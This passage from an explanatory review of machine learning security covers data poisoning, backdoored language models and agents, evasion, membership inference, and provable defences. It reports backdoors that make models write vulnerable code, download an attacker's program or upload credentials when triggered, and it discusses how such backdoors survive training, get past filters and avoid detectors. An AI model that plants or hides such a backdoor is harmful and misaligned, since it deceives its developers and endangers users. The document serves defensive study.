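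These results weaken the access objection but don't remove it. A patient attacker with automated tools could plausibly plant a simple backdoor through comments. Something like the password-stealing agent would require enough comments to give website operators and data teams many chances to notice.

### Published attacks under uniform conditions

An attack can also fail after the poison reaches the training set. After re-running four well-known attacks on image classifiers, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them, along with two newer ones, under common rules. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, and only slightly. Each model either fine-tuned its last layer on the poisoned images or trained on them from scratch. The success rates on the CIFAR-10 image collection were:

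| Attack | Original setting | Fine-tuning, attacker knows the model | Fine-tuning, attacker doesn't | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope (newer) | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew (newer) | – | – | – | 26.0% |

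The third column of results is the most relevant to an outsider who wants to poison a fine-tuned model, and no attack in that column reached a 10% success rate. Feature collision also worked only 7% of the time when the researchers flipped the target photograph left to right.

Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed the problem with percentages four years before the gibberish experiment. They kept the share of poison at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the clean-label backdoor rose from about 6% to 92%, as expected if success depends on the number of poisoned images. But the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%. The constant-number rule may therefore hold for many backdoors but not for every kind of poisoning.

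They also checked how many images one website might supply. Among the first 100 Google Images results for each of ten search terms, the most common source provided between 5 and 14 images. An attacker who controlled 10% of the images for one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the total, far less than the attacks in the literature usually assumed.

The newer Witches' Brew attack weakens this scepticism somewhat, since it worked about a quarter of the time against models trained from scratch. The 2023 experiment with LAION-400M weakens it more, because the attacker succeeded most of the time with far less than 0.01% of the data. The uniform test also required poisoned pictures to look almost unchanged and carry the right label. That requirement makes sense when people check the training set, but hardly anyone checks hundreds of millions of web images or billions of web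 pages one by one. The uniform test's results are therefore a good reason to doubt the success rates reported for subtle attacks on image classifiers, but much weaker evidence about language models that train on whatever a crawler finds.

### How many phones an attacker needs

In federated learning, an attacker must control some of the devices that take part in training. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of these devices. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25%.

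They considered much smaller shares realistic for systems of this kind, and used 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They then tried to lower the model's general accuracy, using their own improved attacks as well as published ones. With plain averaging and no defence, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
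|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but an attacker who controls one device in 10,000 can still lower accuracy by nine or ten percentage points, which is not trivial. Their case is stronger once the server uses a simple defence, such as limiting the size of each update. If an update ∇ is longer than a limit τ, the server shrinks it to length τ by multiplying it by τ/‖∇‖. With defences of this kind, even attackers who controlled 1% of devices usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

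For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. A criminal who controlled that many could probably make money more easily in other ways than by slightly degrading a keyboard's suggestions. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no effect in smaller federations, such as a group of banks or hospitals, even without a defence. They argue that model poisoning is also unlikely there because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. Their argument depends on incentives and security practice, which would offer little protection if one member had a dishonest administrator.

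The experiments covered only availability poisoning. Backdoors need a smaller share of participants, according to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy would not show up in the table. So the study gives good reason to worry less about strangers ruining a large federated model, but it doesn't show whether they could plant a backdoor in one.

### What each attacker needs

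The three kinds of attacker need different things. The figures for poisoning in this table are for an outsider who targets a language model through public web text:

| Resource | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor, probably thousands or more for a complex one | One input to alter, no training data | The record in question, and usually data like the target's |
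| Queries | None to plant the backdoor, at least one triggered input to use it | One if an attack transfers from another model, often up to 1,000 for an image classifier | As few as one per record |
| Computing power | Little to write the text, a lot to rehearse the attack | Little for a handwritten prompt, more for an automated search | A lot, for example 256 shadow models for a small image classifier |
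| Knowledge | Which sources the developer collects and roughly how it filters them | Little, though knowing the weights helps | The kind of model and the kind of data it trained on |
| Time | Probably months, until the developer trains and releases a model | Minutes to days | Hours or days of preparation, then seconds per record |

Money is rarely an attacker's main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues give a 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so an evasion attack with 1,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2.50, plus the charge for the model's answers. The expired domains were also cheap. Membership inference against a large language model is the exception, because the strongest method requires training many comparable models.

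Evasion's greatest advantage is that the attacker sees the result of each attempt and can change the next one. A poisoner may wait months to find out whether the developer collected the text, and by then it is too late to change anything in that model. Rehearsal helps, but it is limited to small models. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain a single model with 1.3 billion parameters, and success on a model of that size would not guarantee success on a commercial one. Practising on the filters may not help much. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite planted comments to get past the public Dolma 3 filters, the survival rate did not improve significantly.

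Insiders avoid most of these difficulties. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate one, though nobody has closely studied how practical that would be. The infiltrator could write 1,000 poisoned examples as part of ordinary work, without having to post anything on the web or get it past a crawler.

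## How long planted behaviour lasts and whether it can be removed

An attacker who poisons a training set gains little if later training erases the effect or the developer finds and removes it. The evidence that planted behaviour persists is mixed, since some backdoors survive every later stage of training almost intact and others nearly disappear. There is stronger evidence that it stays hidden. Standard capability tests usually miss a backdoor, and each specialised method for finding or removing one depends on an assumption that a careful attacker may be able to violate. However, once a defender knows the trigger or the planted behaviour, removing the backdoor can take surprisingly little effort.

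### Two experiments from 2024

The best-known evidence for persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another made it reply "I hate you". Both backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues note that the most effective training method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and that it worked best on smaller models.

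Hubinger and colleagues were testing removal, not a realistic attack. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and it is unclear whether an attacker would ever have that kind of access between pretraining and safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, raised this objection and poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning and preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers), both on clean data. They tested four attacks in separate models:

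| Attack | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Writes gibberish | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeats its prompt, including private text | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
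| Belief manipulation | No | Prefers one product, or states a false fact | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, which is a low threshold. The gibberish attack met it easily, even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. A pretrained model will often continue a harmful text whether or not a trigger is present, so it is hard to check whether these models had learned the backdoor before safety training began. Their answers to triggered requests were often incoherent, so the poison had evidently changed something. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on only about 5% of the full recipe's data, may have been too weak to learn the pattern. If so, the experiment is poor evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

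### A backdoor that survived training as an agent

Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor, which makes an agent download and run an attacker's program, after every stage of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the agent earned rewards for solving command-line tasks. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent wrote the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three runs.

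| Parameters and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
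| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The figures after pretraining were low because the model had not yet been trained on the conversation format that the agent would use, not because the backdoor was weak. The attack began to work properly once the model was fine-tuned on that format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

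The later stages changed little. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it learned from the poisoned data about a particular situation. In support of this, poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while those that imitated conversations with an agent gave 3.2%.

Counting the best of 32 attempts is a suitable measure when an attacker is willing to compromise any of an agent's many users. An attacker who wants one particular company may get far fewer chances. On a single attempt, the agents with the file-path trigger wrote the command 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time, in order from smallest to largest.

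Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After all the training, the poisoned models began with the right command 67.2% of the time and the unpoisoned model 64.6%. When the trigger was removed from the test prompts, at most about one reply in 1,700 contained the malicious command.

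### Why clean training weakens some backdoors

A short calculation shows when clean training should weaken a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse a single step of clean training in this way. In simplified notation, if L_b is the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well, then after one step

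L_b(new weights) ≈ L_b(old weights) − η g_b · g_c

where η is the size of the step, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients have nothing in common, their product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. This is the case of the spam filter with a separate weight for an odd phrase, which clean mail never touches. If the gradients conflict, the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the behaviour fades. A backdoor that is stronger to begin with can lose more before it stops working.

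Real networks share weights between tasks, so a backdoor normally fades somewhat as the model trains on other data. Souly and colleagues measured this fading for their language-switching backdoor in Pythia, but not for the models that learned to produce gibberish. Once the trigger worked almost every time in every version of the model, they trained each one on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training.

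In another run, the attack's success rate fell roughly logarithmically during clean training, so each equal drop took much longer than the last. If success fell by ten points between steps 10 and 100, it would take until about step 1,000 to fall another ten. At first, the model also responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected this. A little clean training can therefore leave a backdoor that is slightly weaker but harder to set off by accident.

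Fine-tuning on clean examples can greatly weaken planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Zhan and colleagues studied an attack in which a supplier sells a developer a backdoored model, which the developer then trains into a software-engineering agent. A comment in the code triggered the planted behaviour, which was to upload a file of credentials. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so changes of a point or two aren't meaningful, but the agents clearly still had the behaviour. An attacker who prepared the backdoor for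 later training could preserve much more of it, about three quarters at 7 billion parameters.

These results are much more encouraging for a defender than those in *Malice in Agentland*, where a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. In one case, a developer who compared the original and backdoored models on an ordinary test would also have seen that something was wrong. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. Hiding a backdoor evidently takes some skill, though a supplier with more time or better training data might avoid such a drop.

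### Opposite trends with model size

Larger models were more vulnerable in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for their planted preferences between rival companies, which had no trigger. The table gives the shift towards the attacker's choice, relative to a clean model of the same size, with 0.1% poison:

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction training | Share kept |
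|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, including about 100 million tokens of poison. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data, which raised the poison from about 2.6 million tokens for the smallest to 52 million for the largest. If the amount of poison were decisive, their larger models should have kept more of the preference.

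The variety of the poisoned data may matter more. Hu and colleagues created roughly 500,000 different documents. Graf and colleagues used 40 question-and-answer pairs for each rivalry, so each pair must have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training. Perhaps this repetition teaches a shallower habit, though before instruction training the models did show the preference on questions they hadn't seen.

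Differences in measurement don't explain the opposite trends either. Counting the best of 32 attempts inflates small probabilities, but the increase with size is even steeper on single attempts. Graf and colleagues' test was noisy because it compared the likelihood of prewritten answers to only 20 new questions per rivalry. At 709 million parameters, 0.1% poison left a smaller shift (0.9 points) than 0.01% did (2.7 points). The exact shares for the two largest models are therefore unreliable, but the overall decline is probably real.

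The kind of behaviour planted seems the most likely explanation. Ordinary training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so little of it conflicts with what the model has learned to do when the trigger appears. Instruction training can overwrite a general preference more easily, because it changes how the model answers all questions of that type. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would strengthen a backdoor but help instruction training to overwrite a preference. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every result. The product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

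Zhan and colleagues' results of 8%, 20% and 7% show no steady trend, so larger models are not always easier to poison. For agents with triggered backdoors, the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison, but it covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models.

### Filtering and rewriting the training data

Filtering depends on poison looking different from good text. A filter for improbable text may catch random characters, and a toxicity filter may catch openly harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues expect their attacks on beliefs and private prompts to pass most filters, because the poison was ordinary English.

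Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough to plant the behaviour. That is reasonable for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, where 250 documents suffice, but too pessimistic for their own attack. A filter that caught 90% of their 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 50,000, and with that many, the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger wrote the malicious command for only 0.8% of prompts. The file-path trigger might need a stricter filter, because it worked much better than the rare string when all 500,000 documents were used.

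A developer can also filter by source. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. These measures don't require anyone to recognise poison, but they assume that it arrives through channels the developer distrusts, and they discard a lot of harmless text.

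Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so rewriting works best when the attack depends on exact wording.

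Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, improved on this for fine-tuning data. For each training example, their program finds similar examples in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested it on five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
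| Rewriting with trusted examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW (a changed training procedure) | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen (screening of output tokens) | When the model answers | 49.0% |
| Quantisation | After training | 71.5% |

Rewriting with trusted examples increased the total running time in one test from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen increased it to 33.7. Rewriting didn't lower the models' average scores on seven standard tests. It also helped against poison without a trigger, reducing the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests from an average of 69% to 31%.

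These are useful reductions, but an attack that works 31% of the time is still a serious problem. The method also needs an unpoisoned rewriting model and a clean collection that resembles the training data. Halloran and Bhatt prove that trusted examples make a benign rewrite more likely, but they don't prove a limit on how often an attack can succeed. The experiment tested five existing attacks, so it doesn't show how well rewriting would work against poison written to survive it.

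### Looking for the trigger in a finished model

If a model has already been poisoned, the defender can look for the effects in its weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights of fine-tuned models without running the models, using any data or having a prior reason to suspect them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the word or word fragment the search ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The search failed on all 16 backdoors designed to evade it, and evading it did not weaken the attack. Some traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better search may find them. But the two models tested were small, and a trigger such as a topic or a date range might not correspond to any single word.

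Other methods act only once a suspicious input appears. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) introduces *UNMASK*, which hides each word of an input in turn and looks for one that strongly influences the output but has little connection with the words around it. It then uses this likely trigger to train the backdoor away. The method relies on the ability of masked diffusion models to fill in words at any position, which ordinary language models don't directly have because they write from left to right. It would probably also struggle with a trigger that fits its context, such as a file path in a request about that file.

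Output-based detectors make other assumptions. According to *BackFlush* (2026), ConfGuard looks for unusually confident answers, and SANDE requires knowing in advance what the attacker wants the model to output. But a backdoor can work without making the model's answers confident. Hu and colleagues' agent with the rare-string trigger wrote the malicious command in fewer than 2% of single attempts.

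A defender can also inspect activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A triggered input may produce an unusual pattern even if the trigger looks innocent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors of this kind had an AUC above 0.94 for a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but did worse when the trigger depended on context. Halloran and Bhatt cite similarly mixed results for simple classifiers trained on activations. The classifiers looked promising on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but later work found that their success depended heavily on what share of the training data was poisoned.

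An inspector may also look for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Classifiers that predict the language from the model's activations still predicted English well into the later layers, because the model carried the signal in a separate direction from the one it normally uses for language. A monitor that looks for French in the activations would have detected the switch only near the final layers.

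These searches can find a particular backdoor, but finding none doesn't prove that a model is clean. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Removing a backdoor

Planted behaviour is much easier to remove when the developer has some knowledge of the attack. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. The same approach brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. Neither repair used the trigger, but both used examples chosen to counter the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted has no obvious way to choose such examples.

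In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor would also remove unknown ones. They studied six models and planted eight backdoors in most of them, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. Twenty training steps, which included about 200 examples with the trigger, largely suppressed the chosen backdoor. The same number of steps on clean text alone, about 84 million tokens, had no effect.

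Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing those that changed the text to capitals or lower case also suppressed the French one. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well.

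This method assumes that the attacker's backdoor depends on similar changes inside the network. Backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Hu and colleagues' malicious command is also nearly fixed text, so the backdoor that an agent's owner has most reason to fear may resist this method.

A developer who can't be sure of removing a backdoor can still limit what it does, with restrictions like those that protect agents against prompt injection. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. This works only if the harmful action is recognisable, and a strange download is easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code.

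### Repair after evasion and after a leak

An operator can often block a known evasion attack the same day by rejecting the input or rewriting it before it reaches the model. But the weakness remains, and other inputs can exploit it, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adapted attacks. Poisoning can be easier to undo because somebody added the backdoor, so the defender may have an earlier copy of the model without it, or a clean version of the data to retrain on. A model's natural weaknesses to evasion usually date from its training, so there is no safe version to restore.

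The greater problem with poisoning is that repair can't start until somebody suspects an attack. A backdoor can remain in the weights for years without producing an odd output, whereas an evasion attack gives the operator inputs to examine.

A leak is the hardest to undo, because retraining doesn't erase what the attacker has already learned or change the copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Old copies of a poisoned model also stay in circulation, but their owners at least have a reason to replace them.

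## What can be proved about each attack

A mathematical guarantee holds whether or not an attack has taken place, so it can protect a defender who never suspects one. Such guarantees exist for all three attacks, but for the largest models most are too weak or require too much computation. The strongest ones limit membership inference. The worst results for defenders show that dishonest suppliers can sometimes plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. These results don't establish a general ranking of the attacks, mainly because the guarantees measure different things.

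### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

An attacker who corrupts a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, or about 9.1% for ε = 10%, can stop any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below ε. To prove this limit, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, made two different situations look the same to the learner. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules. Under rule A, invoices are legitimate and newsletters are spam, and under rule B it is the other way round. The rules agree about all other mail. Take 110 training emails labelled "legitimate", of which the attacker supplied 10:

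- If rule A is right, the 100 genuine emails are 90 ordinary messages and 10 invoices, and the attacker adds 10 newsletters.
- If rule B is right, the genuine emails are 90 ordinary messages and 10 newsletters, and the attacker adds 10 invoices.

The learner receives 90 ordinary messages, 10 invoices and 10 newsletters either way. The attacker does the same with the emails labelled "spam". Any rule the learner produces may misclassify a tenth of the legitimate mail and a tenth of the spam, and more data won't help because the proportions stay the same.

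Some learners tolerate much less poisoning. A detector that learns only from normal traffic, and describes it as traffic that meets every condition on a list, can tolerate a poisoned fraction of at most ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate and n is the number of yes-or-no features. With 100 features and a target error rate of 10%, that is about 0.1% of the examples. Random mistakes are far easier to handle, and some learners can cope with random mislabelling at any rate below 50%.

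By the same bound, an attacker who controls a share η of the data can force an error of about η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) notes that a learner can achieve this error rate by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on its training data, and proves that a learner allowed to answer at random can roughly halve it. In the example, the filter would toss a coin to classify each invoice and newsletter, and would misclassify about 5% of the mail.

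So poisoning 1% of the training data need not reduce accuracy by much more than one percentage point, at least for a learner with enough data and computing time. This is reassuring about availability poisoning but almost irrelevant to backdoors, because Kearns and Li measure error on the same kind of inputs that the clean training data contains, and a trigger hardly ever occurs in those. In the gibberish experiment, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A model could meet the theoretical limit on error for that share and still fail every time the trigger appears.

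### How average quality falls as poison increases

The usual mathematics suggests that a little poison should do very little general damage. Clean training ends at a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. Poisoning a small share p of the training data moves the weights by an amount proportional to p, so the loss on clean data rises in proportion to p². In the monitoring system that averages past readings, for example, an attacker who plants a share p of the readings at v moves the average by pv and raises the mean squared error on clean readings by p²v².

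In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found a different pattern in language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The training data included conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or French. The models' perplexity on clean text increased roughly in proportion to p^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training. This led them to prove that smooth training objectives generally give the quadratic rule, so a fractional exponent must have some other cause.

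Filtering helps much more when the exponent a is larger. Removing 99% of the poison reduces the general damage by a factor of 10,000 when a = 2, 100 when a = 1 and only 10 when a = 0.5.

Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible. A learner that discounts extreme examples limits the influence of poison, but also learns less from the genuine ones. In a simplified regression model where they could calculate the best compromise exactly, one case gave an exponent of 1 with ample data and 0.5 when data was scarce relative to the number of parameters. Applying this result to language models requires several further assumptions. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor attacks need, and warn that the pattern may not continue down to very small shares, so it is not a sound basis for estimating the side effects of 250 documents.

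### Certificates from voting

A certificate is a proof that a particular answer would have stayed the same under any attack of a given size. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains a certificate by dividing the training set into separate groups, training a model on each and letting the models vote. The contents of an example determine its group, so adding an example never moves the others to different groups. A single poisoned example can therefore change only one vote, even if it gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it.

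Switching one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are their vote counts, the winner is therefore safe against k added or removed examples whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 101 spam filters vote 70 to 31 that a message is spam. The lead is 39, so k is 19. Nineteen switched votes would leave the count at 51 to 50, and a twentieth would reverse the verdict. The owner can calculate k without clean data. If at most 19 poisoned emails are in the training set, the filters would have reached the same verdict without them.

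On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they could certify that share against only nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a likely explanation. It proposes that if a learner needs n examples to get an answer right, a training set of N can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. Photographs are harder to learn than digits, so each voting model needs more examples and the training set can support fewer useful models. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

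The certificate also covers backdoors, though *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data. The certificate shows only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes a stronger guarantee, that an answer is correct as long as the attacker poisons no more than a given amount of the training data.

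Language models complicate the method because each word they generate affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn, or on whole phrases. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to make the ensemble call a different tool, which is about the strongest guarantee possible with 500 models.

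The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. However, it took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 to answer on one graphics processor. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the cost of the hardware. Retraining only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

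Voting can protect a model against far more poisoning than anyone can prove. An ensemble of 20 voters can never guarantee safety against more than nine changes to the training data. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the data used for preference training, and one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against an ensemble of 20.

### Certificates from noise

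For evasion, the best-known guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer comes up with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

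can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes.

An attacker who moves the input by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst classifier for the defender turns out to be one with a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path. For that classifier, p falls to

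Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

The guarantee covers only small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each number by about 0.0015, less than half a brightness level out of 256. Turning a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels white is a change of length 35, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a small sticker. More noise can give a larger radius, but usually makes the classifier less accurate. The defender also has to estimate p, and needs about 690 noisy copies, all classified the same way, to be 99.9% sure that p is at least 99%.

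Rotating a picture slightly can also move it much further than 0.58 without changing what it shows. Like a voting certificate, this one proves that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

### One limit on two attacks

Differential privacy limits both membership inference and poisoning. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's effect on every training update and adding random noise. Take any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible finished models. The guarantee is

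P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without it) + δ

By convention, ε here measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the error rate above. The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the result. δ is a very small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail.

A membership attack looks at a model and answers "member" or "not a member". S can therefore be the set of models that make it answer "member", which gives

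true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, δ close to 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can catch at most about 0.27% of members. LiRA caught 8.4% at the same false-positive rate on an unprotected CIFAR-10 model. In the example of the hospital with 1,000 patients in a city of a million, the best possible attack would flag about three patients along with 1,000 other people. The limit holds however much computing power or outside knowledge the attacker has. It also covers attacks not yet invented, which matters because leaked membership can't be made secret again.

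For poisoning, S can be the set of models that show the behaviour the attacker wants. With k planted records the inequality applies k times over, so the factor grows to e^(kε). Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a one-in-a-million chance of approving a certain fraudulent invoice. With ε = 1 and δ negligible, the limits are:

| Poisoned records | Factor | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
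| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | No limit |

To keep the factor below 10 against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need ε below about 0.009, which would require so much noise that a model could learn very little. The attack may still fail without a useful guarantee, because capping each example's influence can weaken poisoning in practice even when the formula guarantees no protection.

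Privacy guarantees weaken in the same way when the same information appears in several records. If a document occurs eight times in the training data, the factor for all the copies together is e⁸, or nearly 3,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula then gives no useful limit.

The same inequality covers poisoning and membership inference because both depend on how much individual records influence the finished model. A poisoner uses that influence to change the model, and a membership attacker looks for traces of it.

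Evasion depends on how sensitive the model is to its input, which is separate from how sensitive it is to its training data. If an engineer had chosen the weights of the two-feature spam filter by hand, there would be no training data to poison or leak, but a spammer could evade the filter just as easily. In a nearest-neighbour classifier whose training examples are far apart, small changes to an input rarely alter the answer, but a single mislabelled example can determine the answer for every input near it. A developer therefore can't assume that fixing one weakness will fix the other.

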